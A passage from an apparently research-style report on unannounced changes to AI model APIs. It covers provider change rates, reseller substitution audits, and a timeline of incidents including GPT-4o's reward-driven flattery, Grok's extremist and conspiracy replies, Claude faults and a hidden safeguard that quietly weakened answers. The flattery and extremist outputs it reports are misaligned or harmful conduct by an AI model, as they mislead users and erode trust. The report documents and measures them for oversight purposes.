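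| Fireworks AI | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius AI | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

At the average rate, an endpoint would change about once every 14 months, but all the changes were found on 29 of the 189 endpoints. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so the number of separate updates was probably slightly lower.

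Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Customers of a hosting company depend on its precision settings, software and chips, all of which can change even though the model's original weights, which anyone can download, do not.

The count includes only large shifts. The researchers compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. The example with "Hello" and "Hi", where S was 0.13, would not have counted. In the laboratory, the method can detect a single step of extra training, but the field study would have missed many changes of that size.

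The researchers also could not check their detections against a list of real changes. None of the four providers whose responses they report confirmed a change, and the researchers wrote to them in June and July 2025, too early to ask about changes detected later that year. The 37 detections are therefore suspected changes, and providers may have announced a few of them somewhere.

### What zero changes at OpenAI means

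OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. That doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If changes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per endpoint-year, the probability of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is exp(−6.9λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

exp(−6.9λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 6.9 ≈ 0.43.

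If OpenAI's endpoints had changed more than 0.43 times a year on average (about once every 28 months), the chance of detecting at least one change would have been above 95%. The other nine providers had 37 changes in 35.9 endpoint-years, or 1.03 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none at OpenAI would have been less than one in a thousand.

This calculation assumes that the detector catches every change. If it caught only half, the upper bound would double to 0.87. The calculation also assumes that all 19 endpoints share the same rate and that the study months were typical.

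The most doubtful assumption is that the endpoints change independently, since OpenAI might well update its serving software for many models at once. If every update affected all 19 endpoints, observing them would provide no more evidence than observing one endpoint for about 0.36 years, and the upper bound would be roughly eight updates a year. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's API was more stable than the typical host's during the study, but weaker evidence about how often OpenAI changes its whole system.

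None of the ten providers was Anthropic or Google, so the study provides no comparable figure for Claude or Gemini.

### Changes found from text alone

The B3IT researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The endpoints were mostly cheap because the researchers excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens.

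They had already begun daily checks of a separate group of 53 endpoints, which ran for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, meaning that their answers matched the reference for at least four days and then clearly differed from it for at least four more.

The 53 endpoints were observed for a total of only 3.3 endpoint-years, so eight changes is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With so few events, the 95% range is wide, from about 1.0 to 4.7. The rate may also be too low, because the four-day rule excluded changes at the start or end of the period. It isn't directly comparable with 0.86, because the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

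At least one of the eight changes was announced publicly. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and recorded this in its changelog. Chauvin describes the switch in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* as silent "though with a public announcement". It was not silent under the definition used here, but customers who didn't read the changelog would have had no other warning.

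Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that these two hosts may have done something similar.

Stability Monitor found large differences between hosts of one model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. DeepInfra probably wasn't releasing a new version every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that a host that spreads requests over different machines can look permanently unstable, which makes it hard to count separate changes.

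In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail. Providers rarely explain these alarms, but Parasail confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers, so the cause was not a new model.

### Hosts and resellers that serve something different

Gao and colleagues used their test to compare 31 versions of Meta's Llama models, hosted by nine companies, with the weights that Meta had published. They collected the hosted models' answers in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 versions differed from the original: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

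Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each set of tests cost less than a dollar.

Only two of the nine companies disclosed an optimisation that could affect answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest declared in the paper. The researchers say they did not share the work with any of the tested providers before publication.

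Resellers are a bigger problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official API is unavailable. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven (45.83%) failed a test designed to identify the model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

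These audits' figures of 11 in 31 and 11 in 24 are shares of endpoints that differed, not annual rates of silent updates. Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with a reference rather than with its own earlier behavior, and Zhang and colleagues write that their data cannot establish whether resellers switched models over time.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have since made audits of resellers much cheaper. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern helps to identify it. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, based on four models. In tests with 16 models, the method detected most substitutions of one model for another.

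However, a reseller can fail this audit while serving the right model, because a changed system prompt or sampling setting can also alter the choices. The method compares the reseller with a stored record of the official API, so an honest reseller could also fail if the developer has updated its own model since that record was made.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share π of requests go to the substitute, the distribution of answers becomes

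P(mixed) = (1 − π) × P(original) + π × P(substitute).

The MMD is a squared distance, so it is proportional to the square of the share of requests sent to a different model. A reseller that diverts one request in ten produces only 1% of the MMD that a full replacement would, which makes partial substitution very hard to detect with a small sample.

### Do dated snapshots drift?

Developers recommend dated snapshots to customers who want a stable model. Several recent papers claim or imply that these snapshots change anyway, but most of the evidence is weak.

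Some claims of unannounced changes rest on the 2023 comparison of GPT-4's March and June versions, which were separately dated snapshots. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), for example, wrongly says that the differences "were not accompanied by version-string changes".

A second claim, made by Liu, is that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 changed between May and June 2026. *EPC* (2026), a proposed standard for such measurements, uses GPT-4o results from the same weeks as evidence that a model's preferences can reverse within a month. But it says that the results came through two third-party gateways and that nobody had repeated them on OpenAI's own API. Many reseller endpoints failed the audit by Zhang and colleagues, so a problem at a gateway is at least as likely as a change at OpenAI.

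Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot on OpenAI's API between June and December 2025 and detected no change, though their method could have missed small ones. Liu's claim is about a later period, so this result doesn't disprove it.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models over 18 months on predicting the band gap, a physical property of materials. One model's root-mean-square error, the paper's measure of accuracy, shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, 20 November 2024. The paper attributes the shift to an undocumented update, yet it cites an OpenAI document for an endpoint change on that date. A GPT-4o snapshot also has that date in its name, so the researchers may have recorded a switch to a new version rather than a change within an old one.

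Ordinary noise can also look like drift. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two Claude Sonnet models judge pairs of answers and then repeated the test without changing the models. On one benchmark, about 5% of one model's verdicts and nearly 15% of the other's flipped between runs.

The amount a model reasons can also change while its name stays the same, and the requested setting can be a poor guide to that amount. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which treats the serving date as part of the system it measures, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning in 96.5% of calls at its low setting. When allowed about 8,000 tokens of reasoning, it typically used seven. If the provider changes the rules that decide when a model reasons, its answers can change substantially while the weights stay the same.

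Chauvin and colleagues also present some evidence of large changes under fixed but undated names, one in gpt-4o on Azure and another in xAI's grok-4. These names may be aliases, so a new snapshot could explain either change.

The two sides of this dispute often mean different things by a "stable snapshot". There is no good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has secretly replaced the weights behind a dated model name. But customers use the whole system, and its behaviour can change even when the weights stay the same. It makes sense for researchers who need to repeat an experiment to record the date and provider as well as the model's name, and to run the test several times.

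### Limits of detection

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but not why. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens. It counts as one of the 37, though customers might never have noticed it. Parasail's change of hardware also set off an alarm, which alone could not distinguish it from a new model.

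The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared hosts on a programming test and found only a moderate link between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). A tiny change in the weights might matter a great deal if it affected how a model responds to requests for dangerous information. After an alarm, an auditor therefore has to test the behaviour that matters, which is slower and costs more.

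Tests of the first token can miss changes that appear only later in an answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin. B3IT also did not work on two of OpenAI's open-weight models at Amazon, because the API hid the models' reasoning, including the first token they produced.

Providers can also make monitoring harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This makes a one-token test considerably more expensive there. A provider that wanted to hide an update could try to recognise the test prompts and keep sending the old answers. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because inconsistencies elsewhere could expose the deception, which would do more damage than the update.

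In principle, cryptography could remove the need for statistics. A provider would attach to each answer a proof that a particular model produced it. But one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Faster schemes exist, but they still need the provider to cooperate.

The largest gap in the evidence is in consumer apps. All the counts above come from APIs, where the tester writes the whole prompt and chooses the model. In ChatGPT, the Claude apps and Gemini, the provider controls more of the system. OpenAI announced five changes to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but only the one on 10 February 2026 also applied to the API, so even a perfect API monitor would have missed the other four. To detect such changes, researchers would have to send repeated test messages through ordinary accounts on each plan, where the terms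 of use allow it. Nobody has yet published a count of silent updates to consumer apps based on such tests.

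## How long did known unannounced changes last before they were noticed and explained?

Outside monitors can show that a model's answers have shifted, but can rarely show why. In a smaller number of cases, the developer has explained what happened and given dates, so we can tell how long the change lasted and how long users waited for an explanation.

The table covers 14 cases from February 2025 to June 2026. Most of the dates come from the developers' own accounts. Developers had disclosed some of these changes, but in places where many users missed them. The explanation date is when the first substantial public account appeared, so a developer may have briefly acknowledged the problem earlier.

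| Case | Start | First outside report | Developer's explanation | Fix | Days to fix | Days to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: sources critical of Musk and Trump | Not known | By 23 Feb 2025 | 23 Feb | By 23 Feb | – | – |
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 Apr 2025 | 24 to 27 Apr | 29 Apr | 29 Apr | 5 | 5 |
| Grok: South Africa | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | 15 May | 14 May | Under 1 | 1 |
| o4-mini: more flagged content | 31 May to 5 Jun 2025 | Not known | 6 Jun | 6 Jun | Under 7 | Under 7 |
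| Grok: extremist posts | 7 Jul 2025 | About 8 Jul | 9 Jul, in full by 13 Jul | 8 Jul | Under 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | 17 Sep | 4 Sep, everywhere by 18 Sep | 30 to 44 | 43 |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 Aug 2025 | Not known | 17 Sep | 2 Sep | 8 | 23 |
| Claude: faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Not known | 17 Sep | 4 to 12 Sep | 9 to 18 | 22 or 23 |
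| ChatGPT: rerouted sensitive chats | Before 3 Oct 2025 | Not known | Before 3 Oct | Not a fault | – | – |
| GPT-5.2: less Extended thinking | 10 Jan 2026 | Not known | 4 Feb | 4 Feb | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Early Mar | 4 Mar | 7 Apr | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Not known | 23 Apr | 10 Apr | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 Apr 2026 | Not known | 23 Apr | 20 Apr | 4 | 7 |
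| Claude Fable 5: hidden safeguard | 9 Jun 2026 | 9 Jun | 9 Jun | About 11 Jun | About 2 | 0 |

In the 12 cases with a usable start date, the median time to a fix was about a week, and so was the median time to an explanation. Developers explained seven of the changes within seven days but took 22 to 43 days to explain the other five.

### GPT-4o and flattery, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

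The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

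honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The two are equal when w is one third. Training favours the honest answer below that weight and the flattering one above it. A developer could add a useful signal, see good results at first, and then reverse the model's preference with a small further increase in w.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks before launch:

| Check | Result |
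|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Safety tests, mostly of misuse by malicious users | No result published, but OpenAI requires a pass before launch |
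| A specific test for flattery | None in the launch process |

Despite the testers' vague unease, OpenAI launched the update because its scores were good and the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because people often enjoy flattery and may rate it highly.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would follow later on 29 April (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI published its first official statement late that night, after what VentureBeat (2025) called widespread reports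 of excessive flattery.

OpenAI later said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its release notes on 25 April, OpenAI described only "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users could have learned from the notes that the model had changed and when, but not that it would flatter them. Earlier announcements alone would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI could not have disclosed an effect it had missed.

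OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not". About a month later, it deployed the o4-mini snapshot without listing it in its release notes.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

The faults in Anthropic's Claude that summer took much longer to explain than GPT-4o's flattery. The flattery came from training, while Claude's faults came from the software and servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a detailed timeline.

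On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

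The share of users affected was larger. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request goes astray independently with probability p, the chance that a user who sends n requests meets the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the initial rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one request going to the wrong server would reach 30% after about 44 requests if the errors were independent. A programmer might easily send that many in a few days. But the errors were not independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

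On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a separate fault by misconfiguring servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations,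 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it could explain users' complaints about Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found it hard to tell the early complaints from the usual ones, which is plausible when a fault affects fewer than one request in a hundred. Some of the August complaints were probably unrelated to the fault. Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect the increase with that day's server change.

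Anthropic's own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred. The company published its explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this, but the postmortem's specific dates, percentages and code make accidental faults a convincing explanation for the period.

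### Grok, February to July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok had three widely reported incidents in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder (2025) dates both the user reports and his confirmation to 23 February. xAI did not say when the employee had made the change, so nobody outside can calculate how long it lasted.

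Users found this one quickly because they could read the prompt, but a prompt may not reveal every change. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

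On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to questions about baseball and pictures of dogs. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document it, on the same day. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

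xAI posted an explanation the following night, Gizmodo reported, and blamed an unauthorised modification. On 15 May, Grok also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust. By 19 May xAI had not said whether this had the same cause, so the effects may have lasted longer than a few hours.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, on 7 July at about 11 pm Pacific time, it updated code that feeds instructions to the Grok account. The update brought back a set of obsolete instructions that made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

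Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces a later apology in which xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem.

### Three quieter changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's automated monitoring detected the rise in flagged content from o4-mini in June 2025. OpenAI did not say what kind of content the monitoring had flagged or how large the increase was, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem was.

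The dates of another change are much less clear. By the beginning of October 2025, ChatGPT's router was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even when the user had chosen a different one. OpenAI wrote on 3 October that it had described this in a recent blog post, but did not say when the rerouting began. It also said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when asked, so users who didn't ask might not have noticed the switch. The rerouting was a deliberate safety measure, and OpenAI kept it but changed the destination to GPT-5 Instant that day.

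An accidental cut in GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time lasted 25 days. It affected the users most likely to care, because they had chosen to let the model think for longer. OpenAI did not say whether users or its own staff discovered the cut.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for the three overlapping problems Claude Code had in the spring of 2026.

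When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

Soon after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium, users said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days, and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

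On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

The bug had gone undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

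On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and scores on one of them fell by 3%. It removed the instruction on 20 April and published the full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after it had lowered the default effort.

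User complaints had by then mixed accurate observations with guesses about motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, recorded many of them nine days before Anthropic's explanation:

| What users said | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| Claude Code became less intelligent in March | Confirmed: lower default effort from 4 March |
| It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools | Confirmed: the bug introduced on 26 March |
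| Usage limits ran out faster than expected | Probably a side effect of the same bug |
| It read less before editing code, from late February | Disputed: the analysis probably misread some of the data |
| Anthropic was weakening its models because it lacked computing power | Denied |

The claim about reading less came from an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had not reduced the model's reasoning but had stopped showing all of it to users. That may explain part of the data. None of the three confirmed changes can explain a decline that began in late February, because the earliest was made on 4 March. Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, which was introduced with Opus 4.6 in early February and lets the model decide how much to reason.

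Some users rejected the lower default effort setting as an explanation because they had already chosen the maximum. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, said that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at maximum effort. The bug that deleted old reasoning could account for complaints like his because it did not depend on the default effort.

Nolan wrote that Anthropic had made the effort change quietly. Anthropic said that it had listed the change in its changelog and explained it in a pop-up window inside Claude Code, so the change was not silent under the definition used here, although the bug was. Anthropic's denial that it weakens its models is narrower than it may sound, because the company did not change the weights but knowingly gave most Claude Code users slightly less intelligent results in exchange for speed and lower token use. Willison (2026)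 summarized this fairly in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, writing that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame.

These problems did not affect Anthropic's API, so the API monitors described earlier would have missed them all.

### Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. The model also had the hidden safeguard described earlier, which weakened its answers about frontier AI development.

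*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the system card. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or adding a small set of specially trained weights. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

At that rate, someone sending typical requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard once:

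1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 10,000.

A tester who asked only about training large models would trigger the safeguard much sooner, but would see just a mediocre answer, which could also be the best the model could do. Outsiders found the safeguard within hours because Anthropic had described it, not because anyone had noticed a weakened answer.

Critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", but none of those quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gave an example of an answer the safeguard had spoiled.

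Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for making it invisible at first. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target fewer requests, so Anthropic could launch sooner and obstruct fewer harmless users.

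The argument has some merit, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. But users may rely on an answer that was secretly weakened, whereas if they see a refusal they can rephrase the question or try another product.

Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June. Flagged requests in the Claude apps now go to an Opus model, with a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks them by default and gives a reason.

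### Deliberate changes, faults and who noticed first

Eight of the 14 cases were deliberate changes, including two that xAI said its employees had made without permission. The other six were faults, meaning nobody had intended the change in behaviour. Deliberate changes with known dates lasted a median of four or five days. The median for faults was between 12 and 17 days, depending on the end date used for Claude's token bug.

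Five of the six faults took more than three weeks to explain, while every deliberate change with known dates had an explanation within a week. This is probably because a developer already knows what it changed deliberately and can undo it at any time, whereas with a fault it first has to confirm that something is wrong and then find the cause. The exception among the faults was the July Grok incident, in which extremist posts on a public social network were obviously not ordinary variation.

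The lower effort default in Claude Code is the main exception among the deliberate changes. Anthropic explained it at once but kept it for 34 days because it still thought the change was right.

Outsiders usually noticed first. Users or journalists drew attention to all three Grok incidents. User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, though its engineers found some of the individual faults themselves once they were looking. OpenAI used both user feedback and internal signals to identify the problem with GPT-4o, and some of its testers had been uneasy before launch.

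The o4-mini snapshot is the only case in which a developer's monitoring clearly detected the problem first. OpenAI was already counting flagged content, so it could see the increase. It had no comparable launch test for flattery, and Anthropic's tests did not measure what users were complaining about. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to test its live systems continuously, but its tests did not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems the following spring, perhaps because those arose in the software around the model.

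### The changes missing from the table

A change appears in the table only if someone noticed it and the developer then explained it, so the table overrepresents obvious changes. Suppose developers make 10 obvious changes and 100 subtle ones, and 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones are noticed and explained. The table would then list nine obvious changes and five subtle ones, even though subtle changes were ten times as common.

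The durations are biased too, in both directions. If users have a constant daily chance q of exposing a fault, the probability that they expose one that lasts L days is

1 − (1 − q)ᴸ.

If users had a 5% chance of exposing a fault each day, they would expose 79% of the faults that last 30 days but only 19% of those that last four. Many short faults would end before anyone identified them. The longest faults may also be missing, because a fault that nobody has found may still be running. The median of about a week therefore describes only changes that were discovered and ended, not silent updates in general.

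Other unannounced changes may be missing from the public record. Anthropic found and worked around the earlier version of its token bug in December 2024, but described it in the postmortem only because removing the workaround had caused a new fault about eight months later. Similarly, OpenAI mentions its deliberate cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time in its notes only alongside the accidental cut, and gives no end date for the deliberate ones.

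The table also over-represents developers that explain their mistakes. Seven of its 14 rows concern Anthropic, largely because the company published two detailed postmortems that each covered three problems. Google has no rows, but Gemini may still have had comparable faults.

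## Can a published safety evaluation be matched to the model being served?

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities and harmful answers, and most publish the results in a system card or similar document. Customers and regulators treat those results as evidence about the product on sale. This makes sense only if outsiders can check a link, called a chain of custody, from the published evaluation to the exact system the developer serves. Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link at nine developers and found no complete one.

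### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The study scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. It scored seven companies that host other developers' models on four separate questions. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

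The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the lowest score, 8, and OpenAI the highest, 23. These totals are a weak measure of whether a safety evaluation can be matched to the model being served, because most of the points are for other things. A developer can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but only one for a working link between its API and its safety evaluation. On the seven questions about safety evaluations, OpenAI and Meta tie with four points each, and Anthropic leads with five.

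The answers to single questions are more useful:

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
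| An evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers test for safety and publish what they find. xAI, for example, used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. But these developers don't give outsiders a way to match the results to a running system.

### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

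An auditor might want to know whether the safety scores in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card apply to the model that a business gets through the API.

The auditor first needs to know which model OpenAI tested. The card gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for members of a product family. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card which snapshot it tested. The auditor could reasonably guess that it was the 7 August snapshot, since GPT-5 launched that day, but couldn't confirm this from the card.

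Even if the guess is right, the auditor cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers being served are the ones OpenAI tested. The API's response includes a model name, but that name is only OpenAI's own statement about what it is serving.

The auditor could instead repeat the tests and compare the scores. This requires the original prompts and grading method, and OpenAI's terms may restrict repeating them. The model must also still be available, and GPT-5 soon won't be available in the API.

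Abraham and Bucknall also point out that OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so an outsider can't tell which revision governed the tested model. This seems like a smaller problem than the others, because a dated archive of the policies would solve most of it.

The example is also rather old. When the researchers consulted the card in May 2026, OpenAI had already released four newer top-tier models. OpenAI has since become somewhat more precise, and its system card for GPT-5.6 at least distinguishes the July and August versions.

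### Anthropic comes closest

Anthropic's newer model IDs are fixed snapshots, and the company wrote in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot. A customer who requests claude-opus-4-7 can therefore find the matching safety document by name.

Some of the numbers in that document come from other versions of the model, though. For certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. If three snapshots score 40, 55 and 48, and Anthropic releases the third, it would report 55. This is a sensible precaution, since the highest score is less likely to understate the danger. But an outsider who tested the released model and got 48 couldn't tell whether the model had changed or had always scored 48.

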